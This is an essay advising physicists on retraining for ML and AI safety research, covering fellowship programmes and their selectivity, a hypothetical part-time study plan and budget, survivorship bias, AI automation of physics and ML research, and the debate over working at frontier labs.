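| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in mid-2026 | Fluent Python; right to work in the US, UK or Canada | – | Over 35% joined Anthropic; over 65% published |
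| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | None, but housing, meals and travel | Good Python; coding test and interview | 5–6% | 6 of 26 had safety jobs, all agreed before the course |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11 weeks | Full funding | Doctoral-level mathematical ability | – | – |
| PIBBSS winter fellowship | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, housing and workday meals | Doctoral or comparable research experience | – | – |

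Anthropic, Iliad and PIBBSS do not appear to publish admission rates. Competition for ARENA is rising fast, with about 370 applications for the January course and 571 for the one that began in May. Its admission rate for the May course is a range because its report gives both 30 offers and 35 people selected.

The programs' outcomes are not comparable. ARENA counted jobs on the last day of a five-week course, whereas some MATS alumni have had years to find one. MATS also selects people who were likely to do well anyway, and its follow-up surveys may miss alumni who didn't do well. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the 123 people who answered the 2025 survey were disproportionately engaged and successful. Anthropic's figures have fallen since its posting for the mid-2026 cohorts, which reported that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers and over 40% received job offers. But offers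 and hires are different measures, and the newest fellows may not have had time to publish.

Work permits will determine which programme some people can join. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, but MATS covers a J-1 visa for the United States and PIBBSS accepts applicants from every country. Economists can also apply to the Anthropic programme's economics and policy workstream, for which Anthropic lists a stipend of $4,615 a week from January 2027. ARENA is a better starting point for anyone who wants a structured course, since MATS discourages applicants who are looking mainly for a curriculum or a credential.

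MATS opens applications on 17 December for a programme that runs from June to August 2027. In its last round, the first form took a few hours and included a 20-minute reasoning test, and some empirical applicants then took a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection*. A language model did the early grading, and roughly 600 applicants reached the mentors. About 120 got offers, or 5.5% of those who applied. MATS had no explicit policy on AI-written answers, but applicants whose text a detector marked as AI-written tended to do worse, so writing the answers oneself is safer.

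In the same analysis, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because weak scorers rarely got in, so the fellows' scores varied little. Even so, a low score is poor evidence that someone would be bad at research, though it is a reason to practise for the next test.

If four programmes each picked 5% of their applicants at random, someone who applied to all four would have a 19% chance of getting at least one place. Strong applicants will do better and others worse, but most people should plan for a first round without an offer. MATS does not hold earlier attempts against anyone and routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

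### An illustrative timetable and budget

The person and figures in this example are hypothetical. A postdoc in theoretical physics knows some Python and has 18 months left on her contract. She starts in January 2027 and spends 12 hours a week on ML. She rents a graphics processor for 25 hours a month at $2 an hour and pays $50 a month for an AI coding assistant, for a total of $100 a month.

| Checkpoint | Work by then | Total hours | She continues if |
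|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | PyTorch, a small language model built from scratch, one reimplementation | 156 | She can reproduce the result or explain why it fails, and wants to do another |
| 6 months | One new experiment, online with its code | 312 | A researcher in the field has criticised it and thinks it worth following up |
| 12 months | A follow-up project, and applications to four or five programmes | 624 | She has an offer, or a mentor who wants to go on working with her |

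If she stops after three months, she will have lost some evenings and $300. If she stops after six, she will have spent $600 and could still try the theoretical route. If MATS keeps its 2026 calendar, applications for its winter programme will close in early September, offers will arrive in November and the programme will start in January 2028, her thirteenth month. Physics departments also recruit postdocs in the autumn, so she should apply for those jobs at the same time.

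She could instead leave her job after six months and study for 40 hours a week. Assuming living costs of $3,500 a month, she would need $35,000, excluding computing costs, to cover the seven months until the programme began and three more in case she had to find other work. She would gain only about 270 extra hours of study before the September deadline, so keeping the postdoc is clearly better unless she has a grant. MATS lists several funders that support independent research or retraining, including Coefficient Giving and Manifund.

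Even the part-time plan leaves little time. People who had just finished the June course told ARENA that learning all of it on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks on average. At 40 hours a week, that is 384 hours, more than the postdoc has in her first six months, so she would have to choose which parts to study. By participants' estimates, the fundamentals and the interpretability material would take about 230 hours, leaving her roughly 80 for her own project. Those participants had passed a coding test, so someone who knows only some Python may need longer.

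One safety research engineer advises newcomers to allow about a year for both learning and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. The postdoc in the illustration stays within that estimate only if her first serious round of applications succeeds. 80,000 Hours gives a much wider range, extending to several years, so some people who stop after twelve months would have got in later. If the postdoc gives up only the weekly study, she loses fairly little by stopping too early, since she can take another job and still spend a few hours on each new round of applications.

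## Where the advice fails

The postdoc in that timetable can check her progress as she goes, but she can't estimate her chances beforehand from the careers of Anthropic's founders. People who tried the same switch and failed rarely give interviews, and the employers who recommend it see only the people who get as far as applying.

### The people who tried and failed

Suppose 1,000 physicists each spend a year trying to move into ML. One lab interviews the best 60 and hires 20, and 18 of those do well. The lab can truthfully report that 90% of its physicist hires succeeded. If 150 of the other 980 find good research jobs elsewhere, 168 of the 1,000 have succeeded, or 17%. If 50 do, the figure is 7%. The lab's 90% is the same in both cases, so a physicist can learn almost nothing from it about the chance of success. It is still a good reason for the lab to keep hiring physicists, which is what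 Amodei was explaining to Midha.

The 90% would also not show that physicists are better than ML graduates. A lab that finds physicists hard to assess may hire only the outstanding ones. Its physicists would then outperform their colleagues even if physicists in general had no advantage.

A person considering the switch can get a better estimate of their own chances than the average, though, by trying a small project first. Suppose that within six months, 70% of the physicists who would eventually succeed and 10% of the others can produce a project that a researcher in the field thinks is worth following up. In the first case above, 118 of the 168 who would succeed pass this test, as do 83 of the remaining 832. Someone who passes has a 59% chance of succeeding, up from 17%. In the more pessimistic case, the chance rises from 7% to 34%. The numbers are invented, but the postdoc would learn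 far more from a result like this than from any founder's biography.

She can also ask people in her department and staff at training programmes whether they know anyone who tried to switch and gave up. If all her evidence comes from people who now work at labs, she is probably too optimistic.

### A field that is no longer young

Amodei's argument from young fields holds only if newcomers have little to learn or veterans' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Newcomers now have much more to learn. NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, accepted about 680 papers in 2017, when Wiblin interviewed Amodei, and about 5,300 in 2025. At an hour per paper and 40 hours a week, the 2017 papers would take 17 weeks to read and the 2025 papers two and a half years. Nobody reads them all, but choosing which to read takes skill that newcomers lack.

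The questions have also become narrower. Kaplan became known for his work on scaling laws by asking a question simple enough to call dumb. By 2026, researchers on that topic were adjusting how two terms in the scaling-law equation interact.

Competition has also grown. One of the founders in Anthropic's recorded conversation left journalism for AI in 2016 and still has emails in which people called the move the worst mistake of a lifetime. By July 2026, "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a running joke among academics, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI is speeding up science and hollowing out universities"), an article in the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026). The article cites a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. It also cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire: new graduates made up only 7% of hires at large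 technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019. SignalFire's figures cover all kinds of jobs, so they are only a rough guide to research hiring.

The second condition still holds. The field keeps producing topics in which nobody has much experience, and a physicist who joins a year-old topic is at most a year behind. The advice therefore works better for new topics than for ML as a whole. A newcomer can tell whether a topic is new by listing project ideas and checking when someone first did each one. If other people finished the first five several years ago, the topic is mature, and the newcomer can either find a newer one or expect an apprenticeship closer in length to a PhD.

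### What physicists misjudge

In the same recording, one of the founders said that "physicists are very arrogant" and counted it as a benefit. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the speaker was probably Kaplan, because the remark continues a point made by someone who had come from physics and discussed AI safety with Amodei. McCandlish also fits that description.

One Anthropic founder argued that years of disappointment had made AI researchers afraid of ambitious ideas, while physicists were used to grand schemes. Ambition mattered for safety too, because people worry about powerful AI only if they believe that someone can build it. Another founder said that people who bet against the consensus contribute a lot even if they are right only half the time. That may be true, but the founders are people whose bets succeeded, so their experience is a poor guide to how often arrogance works.

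It also does nothing to protect a researcher from an attractive theory that is wrong. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of safety research, is sceptical of Paul Christiano's attempts to solve alignment with mathematical proofs, on the grounds that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions". A theoretical physicist may find that hard to accept after years of being rewarded for elegance.

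In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) nevertheless wants more people with a physicist's training to work on theory. He thinks most safety researchers resemble the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines a newcomer, Alice, who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in the diamond example. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into another kind of work. Another newcomer, Bob, picks an easier problem and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. As this happens again and again, the field fills with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

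Wentworth adds that most newcomers at first flinch from the hard part of a problem, whereas physicists tend to see a way to approach it. He says the work requires roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc", and that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including ML, does not give comparable general skill. He cares less about the qualification itself, and has only an undergraduate degree.

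Wentworth's post supports recruiting physicists, but it fits poorly with Amodei's advice. Amodei wanted physicists to run experiments and distrusted safety research done without experiments. Wentworth wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His evidence is his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference, who had chosen to work on such problems. One reviewer objected that the post misdescribes the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on.

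Even so, the cases of Alice and Bob show a weakness in the postdoc's timetable, because requiring a new experiment within six months favours Bob's kind of problem. Someone on the theoretical route needs a different checkpoint, such as explaining convincingly to an experienced researcher why the obvious approaches fail, and should also be able to name a proof or an experimental result that would make them drop their idea. If they can't, they are probably fooling themselves in the way that worried Amodei.

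Neglect of engineering is easier to spot. If a colleague can't run a newcomer's code from the instructions, or the newcomer tends to theorize about strange results before looking for bugs, the newcomer should spend the next month on software. One Anthropic founder's experience is a useful corrective to this neglect. The founder, who was "not great at math", spent about six months wondering whether to work on AI safety. Some advisers said it required being very good at decision theory, but OpenAI said it needed engineers.

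### AI is taking over the work

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues asked experts for research problems with unpublished answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test of 50 problems. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day. One problem is to find the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional spacetime. The published calculation was for five dimensions. Without hints, an AI agent had to find the five-dimensional paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Raju, who had co-written that paper, needed about a day.

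According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results that Raju presented in September 2026. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly 90%. The team showed the model the official solutions so that it could find its mistakes, but it found subtle errors in the solutions instead. After the experts corrected them, it scored 49 out of 50, at an average of under $3 per problem. It still solved 46 without web access.

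These problems came ready-made, whereas physicists usually have to find their own. Chandra and colleagues say from experience that agents have poor taste in problems and are slow to switch to an easier one when they get stuck. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the process by giving agents 56 research projects that had taken physicists an average of about 270 days each. Agents received instructions like those a supervisor might give and had up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27% of its 168 attempts. Its numbers were correct in 46% of attempts, but many of those papers failed a requirement that the physicist who set the task considered essential.

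Physicists then studied 143 attempts by GPT-6 Astra that graders had marked as failed. They found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% and poor physical intuition in 34%. A typical mistake was to check an answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the answer. But the models are improving quickly. The pass rate rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14% for GPT-6 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

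AI is changing ML research in a similar way. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though that estimate is tentative.

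The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Thomas Kwa of METR provides another indication in a note (Kwa, 2026) that starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents have at least doubled each researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

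For someone planning a year of retraining, the trend matters more than the current speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If Todd is right, the labs' need for human researchers may already have collapsed by January 2028, when the postdoc's programme would begin. But his extrapolation relies on one company's data, and METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers. The failures in the physics projects suggest that messier work will take longer to automate.

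If AI will soon do most research, there is also a case for switching sooner, because safety work is most valuable before then and somebody has to check what AI agents produce. That favours applying after six months instead of twelve and leaving routine coding to the agents.

Staying in physics offers only partial protection from AI. According to Kagan-Kans, a Turkish physicist posted on X in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to recreate the core of his PhD thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Chandra and colleagues think that supervisors should no longer give beginners problems like those in their test, except as exercises. Enrolment in US physics PhD programmes also fell by 8% in autumn 2025, and early analysis suggests a further fall of 13–18% in 2026 (Feder, *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, 2026). Most of the decline comes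 from fewer international students rather than AI, but it still makes physics a less certain fallback.

An established physicist has the expert intuition that the agents often lacked, but most of it concerns physics, and building the equivalent in ML would take years. A professor therefore gives up more by switching than a second-year student, who has little such intuition to lose.

Anyone retraining can check for this risk by giving a current AI agent the question behind their last project, without their notes. If the agent reaches the same result in an afternoon and they can't say what they would have added, they should spend the next three months on designing and checking experiments. If they then repeat the test and get the same outcome, that is a reason to stop retraining.

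### Safety, capabilities and the frontier labs

A physicist who learns ML to make AI safer may end up making it more powerful, because both take the same skills and sometimes the same work. According to Anthropic's founders, members of Amodei's safety team did the scaling research at OpenAI. They wanted to forecast progress so that people would take safety seriously, and they needed more capable language models before they could train them with human feedback. The same research led towards GPT-3.

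The founders still believe safety and scaling are intertwined, which is the labs' main argument for working there. Anthropic also points to its policy of requiring more tests and stronger safeguards as models pass certain thresholds, and to its published research on how models misbehave. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, said she joined Google DeepMind because she needed the data, computing power and budget for safety research on frontier models.

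Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. His open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), describes his own "motivated reasoning". For years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Benton (2026) wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* as he was leaving to join METR. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much.

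Benton's argument applies even to a company full of well-meaning people, but it doesn't follow that an individual would achieve more outside. METR's assessment is evidence for both sides. It shows that outsiders can study a lab's most sensitive work, but METR needed Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

Universities also need these people. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that as professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They note that the labs' researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. That gap strengthens the case for independent experts, but it also makes it harder to remain an expert outside the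 labs.

A short stay at a lab may not be a good compromise. ifanr reports on a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper covering about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Around 70% of those who moved from universities to companies were still in industry five years later, and academics who made a lasting move published 65% fewer papers on average. The difference in pay makes returning harder. Among the top 1% of AI researchers by pay, annual income has reached $1.94 million in companies and $392,000 in universities.

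Physicists who care mainly about safety should also consider jobs outside research, such as managing research teams, running training programmes, making grants or advising on policy. Someone who has supervised students or coordinated a large experiment already has some of the skills. Managing people may be harder to automate than running experiments, and advocates of these jobs say too few technically trained people apply. However, there is little published data on how competitive the jobs are, and they would be a poor fit for a physicist who mostly wants to solve technical problems.

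Before accepting a post at a lab, a physicist should ask who can block publication of the team's results and whether those results have ever delayed a product. It would also help to write down possible reasons to leave and give the list to a friend outside the company. Bengio's account suggests that people are poor judges of whether to leave once they enjoy the work.
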